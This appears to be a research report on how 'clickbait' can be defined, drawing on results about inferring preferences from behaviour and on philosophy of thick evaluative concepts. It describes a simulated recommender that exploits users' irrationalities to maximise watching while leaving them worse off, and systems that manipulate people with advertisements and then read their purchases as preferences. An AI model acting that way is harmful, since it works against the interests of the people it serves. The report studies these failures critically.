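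The makers of a dog detector go through the same steps, but Armstrong says that "dog" has a fairly objective definition, despite some ambiguous cases, and that the programmers' choices bring the detector closer to it. He mentions networks that learned to look for human arms when they were supposed to recognise dumbbells. Everyone agrees that an arm is not part of a dumbbell, so getting the network to ignore arms is a correction. If programmers find that a clickbait network looks for a numeral at the start of the headline, they can't tell by inspecting headlines whether this is a similar mistake or whether the numeral is part of what makes a headline clickbait. That depends on whether people who click on numbered headlines want what they get.

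Armstrong draws two warnings from this. The first is that the programmers' assumptions will extend badly to new cases. He thinks people judge what others want using evolved rules of thumb, which work in familiar situations and have no single definition behind them. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes a system that learns from pictures of smiling people with "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with "sad" written on them. The examples do not show whether the smile or the word matters, which becomes a problem when the system is shown a smiling face marked "sad". A clickbait filter could fail similarly if most numbered headlines in its training data led to celebrity photographs and hospitals then began publishing advice as numbered lists.

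The other warning is that programmers' assumptions may differ from users'. That would happen if the filter were written by Brandon Gorrell's New Yorker, who doesn't see what younger readers value in a listicle. In Armstrong's view, programmers can still use their own judgement, but they should know when they are using it so that they can look for cases where users would disagree.

### Why behaviour cannot show what a reader wants

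*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a company cannot discover readers' preferences from click records alone, even with records of billions of clicks.

A *policy* is a complete description of what a person would do in every situation. A *reward function* gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person wants it. A *planner* turns a reward function into a policy. It includes both the person's good sense and their weaknesses, which are tendencies to act against their own preferences. The company sees some of the policy and wants to know the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann make this task as easy as they can by assuming that the observer already knows the whole policy, so more data wouldn't help.

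Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the same policy. For example, if a reader called Maria clicks on every list and scrolls past every news report, someone could still claim that she really wants to read only news reports. The planner "whatever Maria wants, she clicks on lists and scrolls past reports" makes that claim fit her behaviour perfectly. It would fit equally well with the claim that she wants only lists, or that she wants nothing at all, so none of her clicks can count against any of these claims.

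Armstrong and Mindermann single out three extreme explanations that fit any behaviour whatsoever.

| Explanation | Maria's reward function | Her planner | Is clicking on a list good for her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest reward | Yes |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest reward | No |
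| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces her usual behaviour regardless of reward | Neither good nor bad |

All three explanations predict the same clicks, as does the more believable one, that Maria would like to follow the news but is tired in the evenings. But they lead to different conclusions about whether a filter that hides lists would help her.

An assistant that knows only Maria's behaviour also can't guard against falling far short of the best possible outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever the assistant does, some reward function that fits Maria's behaviour makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst shortfall possible.

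They see their result as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without some further premise. They call this premise a normative assumption. It concerns what people want, or how rational they are, and cannot be inferred from observed behaviour. Facebook made such an assumption in 2014, when it trusted clicks on link previews but not clicks on teasing headlines.

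### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, does not rule out the planner that ignores what Maria wants. A scientist would normally reject such a contrived-looking planner in favour of something simpler. Occam's razor is also the usual response to theorems which show that nobody can learn without assumptions.

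They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for Maria's policy is a million bits long. If an explanation fits her behaviour, running its planner on its reward function produces her policy, so the explanation can't be much shorter than a million bits. The fully rational explanation consists of the million-bit program plus a short instruction to reward whatever the program outputs, and the other two extreme explanations need similarly short additions. All three are therefore close to the minimum length, and no sensible explanation can be much simpler.

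Simplicity also fails to distinguish a sensible explanation from its exact opposite. One explanation of Maria's clicks is that she wants to be well informed and pursues this a little lazily. Another reverses both the reward function and the planner, so that she wants to be ignorant but pursues the opposite of whatever she wants. The two reversals cancel out, so the second explanation predicts exactly the same clicks, and it is longer by only about two minus signs.

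The length of a program, however, depends on the programming language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a fixed amount, but depending on the languages, that amount can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation of human behaviour is the single character "0" and every alternative is enormously long, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result is false for such a language. They claim it only for "reasonable" languages, in which operations like reversing a sign take little space, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The possibility of a specially designed language doesn't help the company much, because designing it would require already knowing what people want.

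They have shown that the extreme explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. They also argue, less formally, that a sensible explanation is much more complex. It would have to specify every human bias exactly. For example, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would also depend on who was judging, because cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and people change their minds about which choices are rational. Thinkers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

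The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these arguments are weak and would count equally against using Occam's razor in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. They could instead say that the universe began as an empty void, and that the only law is a list of everything that happens afterward. This silly theory can't be much longer than the shortest description of events, but most people still trust simplicity to lead physicists to the real laws.

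Kokotajlo's main point is that the sensible explanation could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. Perhaps the most compact way for Maria's million-bit program to produce her clicks is to represent what she wants and how she pursues it. The extreme explanations would then contain the sensible one, plus a little extra. That small addition may be enough to make them much less likely than the sensible one, since under the usual rule each additional bit halves an explanation's probability, and twenty bits make it about a million times less likely.

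Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict what happens, which corresponds to working out the policy. He said that dividing a policy into wants and weaknesses is a further step. He added that one could easily rule out the three extreme explanations, but others almost as bad would take their place. He also pointed again to the reversed explanation. Kokotajlo replied that one can reverse parts of any theory this way, and that this has not made Occam's razor useless elsewhere.

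Kokotajlo seems right that Armstrong and Mindermann have not shown the sensible explanation to be longer than the extreme ones, and they present that claim only as a conjecture. But the reversed explanation is still a problem even if Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true. Which version is shorter may depend on whether the programming language has a shorter command for finding the largest number or the smallest, which has nothing to do with Maria. The choice also matters more than it usually does in physics, because a filter that acts on the reversed version would give her the opposite of what she wants. Kokotajlo also suspects that simplicity is not enough. A better theory of the mind may not divide it neatly into a planner and a reward function, and people would then have to debate which parts an AI system should serve and which it should correct.

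### A recommender that treats listicles as a weakness

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a recommender that exploits users' weaknesses, which they call irrationalities. Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 random videos for a user and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Every video has ten features with values from 0 to 1. Five relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline. The other five relate to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers, sound inconsistencies and listicles. Each user has ten matching numbers for how much they enjoy the preference features and how susceptible they are to the other five.

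Let d_R be the distance between the user and the video on the preference features, and d_p the distance on the irrationality features. To find each distance, square the five differences, add them up and take the square root. Then:

chance of watching to the end = exp(−(d_R² + d_p²))

value to the user = 10 − 100d_R²

Doing something else has a value of 0, so watching is good for the user only if d_R² is below 0.1. Whether the video matches the user's weaknesses affects how likely the user is to watch, but not the value of watching.

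Across 150 users, a recommender that knew everything about them and maximised watching got them to finish an average of about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off, with an average value of about −2.4. An "aligned" recommender, which always picked the video that best fitted the user's preferences, got them to finish about 46%, with an average value of about +3. A recommender that began with no knowledge of its user started below 40%, and its completion rate rose as it learned. One that began knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm at first, but became more harmful as it discovered the user's weaknesses. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values.

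The simulation shows how a system can become better at holding people's attention while serving them worse. But some of the results depend on numbers that Gorman and Armstrong chose. If they had written 15 instead of 10 in the second formula, every video watched would have been worth five points more, and even the recommender that maximised watching would have left users better off on average. They also give no argument for counting listicles as an irrationality. In a footnote they warn that programmers who use labels that are "'obvious' but value-laden" may build in assumptions without realising it, and their own label is a good example. The label did not affect their results, because the features in the simulation are only random numbers, but it would matter in a real recommender.

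An example invented for this report, with one feature of each kind, shows how much. A user's preferences are 0.8 for story and 0.9 for list format. Video A has the right kind of story but is hardly a list, while video B has a slightly worse story and exactly as much list format as the user prefers.

| | Story | List | Chance of watching | Value if liking lists is a weakness | Value if liking lists is a preference |
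|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 10 | −54 |
| Video B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 9 | 9 |

Video A matches the user perfectly on story and is 0.8 away on lists, so the squared distances add up to 0.64 and the chance of watching is exp(−0.64), or 0.53. The first formula adds the two kinds of distance, so it gives the same answer whether liking lists is a weakness or a preference. The second formula counts only preferences. If liking lists is a weakness, the mismatch on lists doesn't lower A's value, and A is worth 10, one more than B. If it is a preference, the mismatch lowers A's value by 64 points, to −54. An aligned recommender should therefore choose A in the first case and B in the second, although the user behaves identically in both. Moving a feature between the groups is a quick test of whether a recommendation depends on a value judgement.

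The company doesn't necessarily have to be certain before it acts. If it assigns probability q to the user's liking for lists being a weakness, A is worth 10q − 54(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 9 only if q is above 63/64. With these numbers, the company should recommend B unless it is more than 98% sure. But it can't learn q from viewing data, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give.

The same ambiguity affects judgements about manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases could also mean that the advertisements overrode what people wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann propose that a system overrides someone's preferences when it puts them in a situation where they will act badly by their own standards. Applying this definition requires knowing those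 standards. One uncomfortable consequence they note is that the system that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person, as a clickbait filter does on a small scale.

### Learning people's weaknesses from data

Programmers might avoid assumptions about people's weaknesses if a system could learn those weaknesses from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. In their example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A system that assumes people are roughly rational can't tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

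Shah and colleagues simulated agents moving around a grid with good and bad squares, and gave the agents known weaknesses. One kind of agent sets out for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way, much as someone might open a news site to read about an election and end up reading a list. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planners and used it to work out the agents' rewards.

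Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the experiments needed added assumptions. One was that an agent plans in the same way in similar tasks. The other was either that the agent is close to rational or that the system already knows the true rewards for some of the tasks. Even so, the results were mixed. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong weakness, but the network's imprecision outweighed this gain. Better networks might reduce that loss, but the assumptions would still be needed. If the system needs to know the true rewards for some tasks, someone has to tell it whether readers really want at least some of the articles, which is what annotators do when they label clickbait.

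*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a similar approach, training a system to infer rewards directly from behaviour that may be irrational in any way. This training also requires examples for which someone already knows the right answer.

Most methods instead assume a particular model of behaviour. A common one is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. Suppose a list and a news report appear together 100 times and a reader picks the list 80 times. The odds are 4 to 1, and the model takes the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, as the amount by which the reader values the list more. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that this model reliably identifies the best options only if people choose the best option most often. Armstrong's definition of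 clickbait includes the cases where they don't. If the reader wishes they had read the report on most of those 80 occasions, more data will only raise the probability that the system assigns to the wrong answer.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both examine whether small errors in a model of human behaviour can lead to large errors in the preferences inferred from it. This matters because, as the first paper argues, no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of error. *Supervised Reward Inference* reports a 2023 finding that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

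The problem also affects the training of language models, which companies base partly on people's choices between two answers. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, assumes that such choices depend on attention and habit as well as on value:

log-odds of choosing an option = default + attention × difference in value

The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, so it is 1.39 for the reader who picks the list 80% of the time. That could mean that the reader values the list 1.39 more, pays full attention (1) and has no default tendency (0). The reader could instead value the list 1 less, pay half as much attention (0.5) and have a default tendency of 1.89 to click on anything with a large numeral, since 1.89 − 0.5 is also 1.39. Xing proves that, for any values, some set of defaults will fit the observed choices, so a larger model or more choices of the same kind can't solve the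 problem.

Xing also shows that the usual method can rank options wrongly even when people's choices between every pair favour the better one. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. People choose A over B and A over C only 52.5% of the time because the differences are hard to notice, but they choose B over C 62% of the time because that difference is obvious. The usual method then gives A a score of about 0.27, B 0.33 and C 0, putting B first because it beat C by a wider margin than A did.

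Other measurements can help. In an experiment that Xing reanalyses, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response times indicated it, falling from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. A company could also measure how quickly people click, but the results would be harder to interpret because a fast click could reflect a strong preference or an impulse that the reader will regret.

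People may also click on things to find out whether they like them. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this kind of learning in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, using the example of someone who tries several genres of film before discovering that they like thrillers best. One of their models assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero over time. An observer who treats the person's latest choice as the right one can then identify the best option almost as fast as the person does, but no method can guarantee that the observer will learn how much better it is. A second model makes the stronger assumption that the person's own estimates approach the truth and that their choices follow those estimates with some noise. The observer can then work out each option's value from how often the person chooses it.

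These results are encouraging in the case of a newcomer who opens six listicles to see whether they are any good. They don't apply to someone who has clicked on listicles for years and regretted it each time, because both models assume that people eventually learn from their mistakes.

### Regret as evidence

Like clicks, expressions of regret can't show what a reader wants, because what someone says is also behaviour and the theorem applies to it too. In the essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers a person who is happy to receive a sword and unhappy to receive an iPhone. Most people would conclude that the person prefers the sword, but the person's words could be false or said for their own sake. The same is true of answers to surveys.

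If we add the normative assumption that expressions of regret show what people really want, it follows that the person prefers the sword. It does not yet follow that the person is rational, because someone fully anti-rational might want the sword, intend to lie about it and fail. But simplicity becomes useful once we have made the assumption. If people repeatedly try to get the things they later say they are glad to have, the simplest explanation is that they are mostly rational.

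The assumption that expressions of regret reveal people's preferences is not always true. People tell a beloved relative that they like a present when they don't. A commenter on the essay imagined someone who regrets every choice, and we could learn nothing about that person's preferences from their regret. A reader might also say "I can't believe I clicked on that" about a celebrity list because it sounds better than admitting they enjoyed it. Armstrong suggests asking people when their expressions of regret are genuine, but that requires trusting their answers. A sequel with the same main title, *Normative assumptions*, proposes using people's other statements as well as their expressions of regret.

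A company could in principle look at how people make decisions instead of at what they do or say. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she calls because she has worked out from the cards that she will probably win, she wants the money. If she calls because Bob's behaviour suggests that *he* will win, she is trying to lose. The call alone doesn't show which she wants. Her decision process can, but only if the observer knows what each part of it means. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this would be hard to work out for a human brain, because nobody has labelled its parts.

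### What people already share

The theorem seems to conflict with ordinary life, since people constantly work out what others want, and those others often agree that the guess was right. Armstrong says he found the result counter-intuitive himself. His explanation is that people make normative assumptions, and that nearly everyone has evolved to make much the same ones. For example, if someone pays more for chocolate because of the digits in their social security number, almost everyone considers that a mistake rather than a preference.

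He therefore concedes that people should generally trust their intuitions when they judge others in familiar situations. He also accepts that programmers may use their own assumptions to define clickbait, which may be the only way to do it until someone solves the general problem. But his warnings about new situations and differences between people still apply. A programmer can probably be confident that readers want to know the signs of a stroke, but should be less confident about whether a teenager's forty captioned photographs are a waste of time.

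Some of Armstrong's readers object that an assumption everyone shares may be true. He replies that the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. He says people choose to accept the assumption because it fits their intuitions, while a moral realist, who believes there are facts about what is good, takes those intuitions as evidence that it is true. Armstrong and the realist would label the stroke headline the same way, but they might disagree about a headline on which intuitions conflict, because the realist thinks one side must be mistaken.

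Assumptions can also be widely shared and wrong. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found evidence of this in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*. They asked language models from 2024 to predict a large collection of people's choices between gambles, and defined the rational choice as the gamble with the highest average payoff. People's actual choices had a correlation of 0.48 with that standard. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94, so it expected people to be much more rational than they were.

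Liu and colleagues also compared how people and models infer what someone likes from what that person chooses. GPT-4o's inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, and both were close to what one would infer by assuming the person was rational. People and models can therefore agree about someone's preferences because they make the same mistake. So a company could not show that its clickbait labels were right by pointing to agreement among its annotators, or between them and a language model.

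The gambling study's standard of rationality is also questionable. By that standard, someone is less rational for taking a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11, which is worth 50 cents more on average, but the person may simply prefer certainty. Liu and colleagues treat caution about money as a departure from rationality, much as Gorman and Armstrong treat a liking for lists as one.

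## The view that describing and condemning cannot be separated

A company that followed either of the first two views would handle "clickbait" in two steps, first describing headlines or readers' behaviour and then judging or guessing whether readers would be better off without what it had described. Some philosophers think that certain words can't be split into a description and a judgement. On their view, nobody can reliably tell which acts are cruel without some sense of what is bad about cruelty, and something similar could be true of clickbait.

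In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams gave the name "thick" to concepts that describe and evaluate at once, such as those expressed by "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous". "Good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" express thin concepts. Someone who calls an act bad condemns it but reveals almost nothing about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that people who call an act selfish normally condemn it, but a bad act is selfish only if the person puts their own interests ahead of other people's. Williams said that thick concepts are guided by the world, because whether they apply depends on how things are, and that they also guide action, because they often give someone a reason to act.

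"Clickbait" seems to fit this account. A headline that misspells a minister's name is bad but isn't clickbait, because the mistake doesn't lure anyone. People who call a headline clickbait are usually giving readers a reason not to click, or editors a reason not to publish. The word might instead be a pejorative like "wingnut", which insults people for their politics, and philosophers disagree about whether pejoratives work the same way as "cruel". But it is fairly easy to say in neutral words what makes someone a "wingnut", while thick terms are typically hard to paraphrase this way. "Clickbait" seems hard to paraphrase too, since people who have tried have variously suggested withheld facts, exaggeration, broken promises and formulaic writing.

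### A description plus an attitude

R. M. Hare thought that a word like "selfish" has a descriptive meaning and an evaluative one, and that the descriptive meaning is more firmly attached. His test was to ask which meaning people could change and still be understood. If believers in unrestrained capitalism began to praise selfishness, others would still know which acts they meant, but if they began to call generous acts selfish, others would think they were misusing the word. With "good", the evaluative meaning is more firmly attached, since people can apply the word to very different things as long as they are praising them.

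Hare's test gives a mixed result for "clickbait". A marketing manager who said "we need better clickbait" would be understood, which suggests that the disapproval is optional. But publishers have applied the word to very different kinds of headline without seeming to misuse it, and these uses have little in common except disapproval. "Clickbait" may therefore be thinner than "selfish". Samuel Scheffler suggested that thickness comes in degrees, with words like "fair" and "just" somewhere in the middle.

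Simon Blackburn also separates the description from the attitude, partly because he thinks criticism depends on separating them. His example is men who call adult women "cute". They notice an infantile, unthreatening appearance and react with admiration. Blackburn argues that nobody could object to the admiration if it were inseparable from the description. Similarly, someone who thinks contempt for listicles is snobbish wants to be able to say that an article is a numbered list and that nothing is wrong with that. Philosophers who reject the separation can reply that "cute" still implies something general about a woman's appearance, so a critic can deny that such an appearance deserves admiration.

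Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some descriptions bring an evaluation with them. If a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect, she thought, nobody can consistently deny that it is rude. And if rude remarks are bad in some way, that description is enough to show that the remark is bad. A common reply, modelled on one of Hare's, applies the same reasoning to words whose associated values many people reject. An overtly sexual display would be lewd and therefore bad in some way, yet many people agree that a display is overtly sexual and see nothing bad in it. Likewise, someone who enjoys teasing headlines as they enjoy riddles can agree that a headline withholds a fact but deny that this makes it bad.

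### Whether any description matches the word

John McDowell attacked the two-part account in 1981. He imagined a close-knit community with its own concept of some virtue, and an outsider who doesn't share the community's concerns. If the concept were a description plus an attitude, the outsider could learn the description alone and then apply the word to new cases just as the insiders do. McDowell thought there might be no such description. Perhaps only someone who understands why the insiders care about the cases can see what unites them.

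According to the *shapelessness thesis*, no descriptive similarity unites the things an evaluative word applies to. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* collects several examples that philosophers have used to support it. Margaret Little points out that kicking a dog, teasing a sensitive person and forgetting to invite someone to a party can all be cruel, while causing pain during a spinal tap is not. In Simon Kirchin's example, refusing chocolate to a child who badly wants it might be cruel, but kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all.

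Headlines vary in a similar way. An editor who leaves an injured footballer's name out of a headline may be baiting readers, but one who leaves a film's ending out of a review's headline is being considerate. Leaving out a crime victim's name is usually decent, unless the headline hints that the victim is famous and invites readers to find out who it is.

Williams and Hilary Putnam thought that description and evaluation are fused in a thick concept, and Putnam used thick concepts to attack the sharp division between facts and values. But even if McDowell is right about the outsider, that doesn't show that the two are fused. Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka showed why in 2009 by analysing "distributively just". On their analysis, to call a distribution just is to say that it is good, and that it has certain properties as a distribution that make any distribution with them good. The word's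 meaning doesn't specify those properties, so an outsider who didn't know which properties make distributions good couldn't apply the word, even though the analysis contains only a thin evaluation and a description.

A similar analysis of "clickbait" might be:

*A headline is clickbait if it is bad, and it has certain features, in the way it attracts clicks, that make any headline with those features bad.*

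This view would explain how Facebook's staff, publishers and researchers can all understand the word "clickbait" and still list different features. They agree that clickbait attracts clicks in a bad way but disagree about which ways are bad.

Elstein and Hurka also describe concepts whose descriptive part contains a second evaluation. Acting courageously, for example, means accepting a risk for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm, so one has to know what counts as a good. Clickbait is similar if it means headlines that attract clicks without giving readers enough in return, because "enough" depends on what is worth a reader's time. An engineer who replaces "enough" with "thirty seconds of reading" has still made that judgement.

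In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reject shapelessness itself. People learn a word like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to acts unlike any they have met. They argue that this would be impossible if the examples had no descriptive pattern in common, because learners would have nothing to generalise from. The pattern may be one nobody can put into words. They also point out that descriptive information constantly changes moral judgements. We may think someone was wrong to break a promise, change our minds when we learn that it saved a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result.

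McDowell could accept the promise example. He agrees that two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ descriptively. But this doesn't guarantee that all cruel acts share a descriptive feature that other acts lack. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that shapelessness conflicts with the truism that words apply to things because of how those things are. In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) offers what he calls a limited defence of shapelessness against this argument.

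The argument from learning seems harder to answer. McDowell's best reply may be that learners pick up an evaluative pattern. A child who hears adults call things cruel already knows what it is like to be hurt, and uses that knowledge to understand what the examples have in common.

Väyrynen thinks shapelessness, even if real, has little to do with values. It may be impossible to pick out everything painful without using the concept of pain, yet "painful" is not an evaluative word. Even "horse" and "red" are hard to define in other terms. He also argues that philosophers have neglected context. Old redwoods and old bumblebees can differ greatly in age, but the standard for "old" is simple once people know which they are discussing. Similarly, there may be no single amount of withheld information that makes a headline clickbait, but there could be a fairly clear standard for weather forecasts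 and another for film reviews.

### What a trained classifier could show

A classifier resembles McDowell's outsider. A program that counts numerals and contractions sorts headlines without any concern for whether they waste people's time. If it sorted new headlines just as people do, its rules might seem to provide the value-free description that McDowell doubted was possible. None of these philosophers applies the dispute to clickbait filters, so what follows is an inference from their arguments.

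Sorting the training headlines correctly would show nothing, because a program could memorise them. Success on new headlines from the same sources would show that the program had found some pattern, though possibly the wrong one. Chakraborty and colleagues' detector, for example, may have learned BuzzFeed's house style. McDowell's claim is about new kinds of case, so a better test would use headlines from a time when readers' concerns had changed.

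Mordecki and colleagues' collection labels a November 2020 headline about an unnamed athlete's coronavirus infection as clickbait, but not a similar one from June. By November, matches were going ahead despite infections. A program trained only on the wording of the June headlines would probably treat the two alike.

That failure wouldn't prove McDowell right. Whether matches are going ahead and what readers already know are also descriptive facts, and a program given them might sort both headlines correctly. However many programs fail, another might succeed with more facts. Väyrynen adds that if a pattern is merely too complex for language or thought, that doesn't establish shapelessness. According to Weinberger (2024), in *The Rise of Particulars*, machine learning models often retain more of the complex patterns that distinguish cases than a human mind can grasp. This supports Jackson,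 Pettit and Smith's idea that people could be following a pattern they can't state.

Even a program that matched people's labels perfectly would not settle the whole dispute. It would show that the annotators' verdicts follow a descriptive pattern, but not that the verdicts are correct, and the shapelessness thesis is about the things to which a word correctly applies. A large language model would be a less useful test than a simple classifier because it has learned from a great deal of human writing, including complaints about clickbait. If it sorted headlines well, it might have done so by picking up what people find objectionable about them, and its success would then not show that an outsider to that evaluation could apply the word.

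### Whether the condemnation is part of the word's meaning

Everyone in this dispute agrees that people who call an act cruel normally convey that it is bad. Väyrynen argues that this judgement comes from how people use the word and isn't part of its meaning.

Part of his evidence comes from people who reject the values associated with a word. People who see nothing good in sexual restraint tend to avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", neither of which implies that she is. If praise were simply part of what "chaste" attributes to Isolde, it should disappear in the denial and the question. Instead, anyone who says either still seems to take for granted that chastity is good.

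People can also set the evaluation aside in some ways but not others. It sounds wrong to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish and then add that you don't mean to imply it's bad. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many speakers find nothing wrong with calling Isolde chaste in a neutral sense while leaving open whether chastity is good. Matti Eklund gives the example of someone who enjoyed a carnival but felt it lacked lewdness, and who hopes next year's will be lewd.

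Väyrynen's explanation is that the evaluation is normally "not at issue". When someone calls a show lewd, their main point is that the word fits the show. Listeners also understand that the speaker disapproves, because they know most people who use the word do. The disapproval stays in the background unless someone challenges it.

If "clickbait" works like this, someone who asks "Is this headline clickbait?" already implies that clickbait is bad, and so does someone who answers "no". Annotators who disagree about a headline will discuss whether it exaggerates or withholds something. They could label thousands of headlines without asking whether clickbait deserves to be hidden.

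If a word is evaluative because of how people use it, it could also stop being evaluative when they use it differently. Hare noted that in sewage-disposal manuals "a good effluent" is a technical term. Researchers could similarly agree to call a headline clickbait whenever it scores above 0.5 on some test, without intending disapproval. But a company that then demotes headlines because they are "clickbait" is treating the word as a criticism again.

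Most philosophers who write about thick terms still think the evaluation is part of the meaning. This easily explains why it sounds contradictory to call mocking an insecure person cruel but "not bad in any way". Brent Kyle has offered another explanation of why people avoid asking whether Isolde is chaste. If being chaste means being good for showing sexual restraint, people who see nothing good in such restraint must think nobody is chaste. Asking the question would suggest they think Isolde might be.

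Surveys have not settled the matter. Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter found in 2021 that the evaluation is harder to cancel for negative words such as "rude" than for positive ones such as "friendly". They tested only blunt cancellations like the cake example, which Väyrynen agrees sound wrong. Still, if the result extends to "clickbait", researchers who say they mean the word neutrally may not convince their readers.

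### "Listicles are clickbait" as a persuasive definition

In *Persuasive Definitions* (1938), the philosopher Charles Stevenson described how speakers can use a word's emotional force to change people's attitudes. In a persuasive definition, the speaker changes what a word describes but keeps its emotional force, so people feel about the new thing as they felt about the old one. The speaker may do this without realising it.

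ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, a reference article from a French language-research laboratory, sets out his main example. Two people discuss a friend. One criticises the friend's education, conversation, literary references and subtlety of mind, and concludes that he lacks culture. The other praises the friend's imagination, sensitivity and originality, and says that he has "far deeper culture" than many people. The second speaker is using the word "culture" to get the first to admire imagination as people usually admire education, not to report a new fact about culture.

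"Listicles are clickbait" can work in the same way, with disapproval in place of admiration. At first, people disapprove of clickbait because it attracts clicks and gives readers too little in return. Someone then applies the word to any article written as a numbered list, regardless of what readers get from it. The word sounds as bad as it did before, so listeners begin to disapprove of lists. They may think less of "7 Warning Signs of a Stroke", even though the original reason for disapproving doesn't apply to it.

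Writing the reasoning out as an argument makes the mistake easier to see:

1. Listicles are clickbait.
2. Clickbait is bad for readers.
3. Therefore, listicles are bad for readers.

If "clickbait" includes all listicles by definition, the first line is true but the second needs evidence, because some listicles are useful. If "clickbait" means headlines that give readers too little in return, the second line is plausible, but checking the first would require reading a lot of listicles. The argument seems to need no evidence only because the word changes meaning between the two lines. If the argument used a plain description instead, such as "these articles are numbered lists, so they are bad for readers", few people would accept it without asking for a reason.

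Geier's 2014 article, which treated Facebook's announcement as an attack on listicles, made this connection without arguing for it. Ben Smith instead defined clickbait narrowly, as headlines that break their promises, which exempted BuzzFeed's headlines from the disapproval the word carries.

A persuasive definition isn't necessarily dishonest or wrong. Someone who wants to extend "clickbait" to listicles could present evidence that most people regret reading them, which would give the disapproval a basis. But once engineers have built the definition into a filter, they no longer need to persuade anyone, and the stroke article ranks lower even if every reader would reject the definition.

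Stevenson's account fits well with Hare's and Blackburn's, because it assumes that a word's descriptive meaning can change while its emotional force remains. McDowell might answer that the two speakers have different concepts of culture, each with its own point. Their disagreement would then involve more than redirecting a feeling, and they would need to discuss what is worth admiring in a person.

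### Factual claims that depend on a value judgement

A company that has chosen a definition will want to know, for example, whether demoting clickbait makes people read for longer. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such statements *mixed claims*. A claim is mixed if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
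2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person.)

One of her examples is the claim that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Some psychologists measure well-being by the balance of positive and negative emotions, some by people's satisfaction with their lives, and others by how well people function. Researchers who choose one take a position on what it means for a life to go well. Seznam.cz's finding that its penalty reduced the amount of heavy clickbait users saw is also a mixed claim if its annotators' idea of clickbait involved a judgement about what readers should get for a click.

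Researchers can take on a value judgement without making it themselves. A psychologist who uses a standard life satisfaction questionnaire relies on its designers' view of well-being, and an engineer who downloads a set of labelled headlines relies on the annotators' view of clickbait. Alexandrova distinguishes this from the role of values in deciding how much evidence is enough. A company that changes its threshold for demoting headlines changes how cautious it is, but its definition of clickbait remains just as value-laden.

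Ernest Nagel wanted scientists to estimate without approving or disapproving, so he would presumably have them state the definition as a condition, as in "If clickbait means headlines that withhold information, then demoting it increases reading time." Researchers can assert this without endorsing the definition. Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose which definitions to study, and she considers three ways of choosing.

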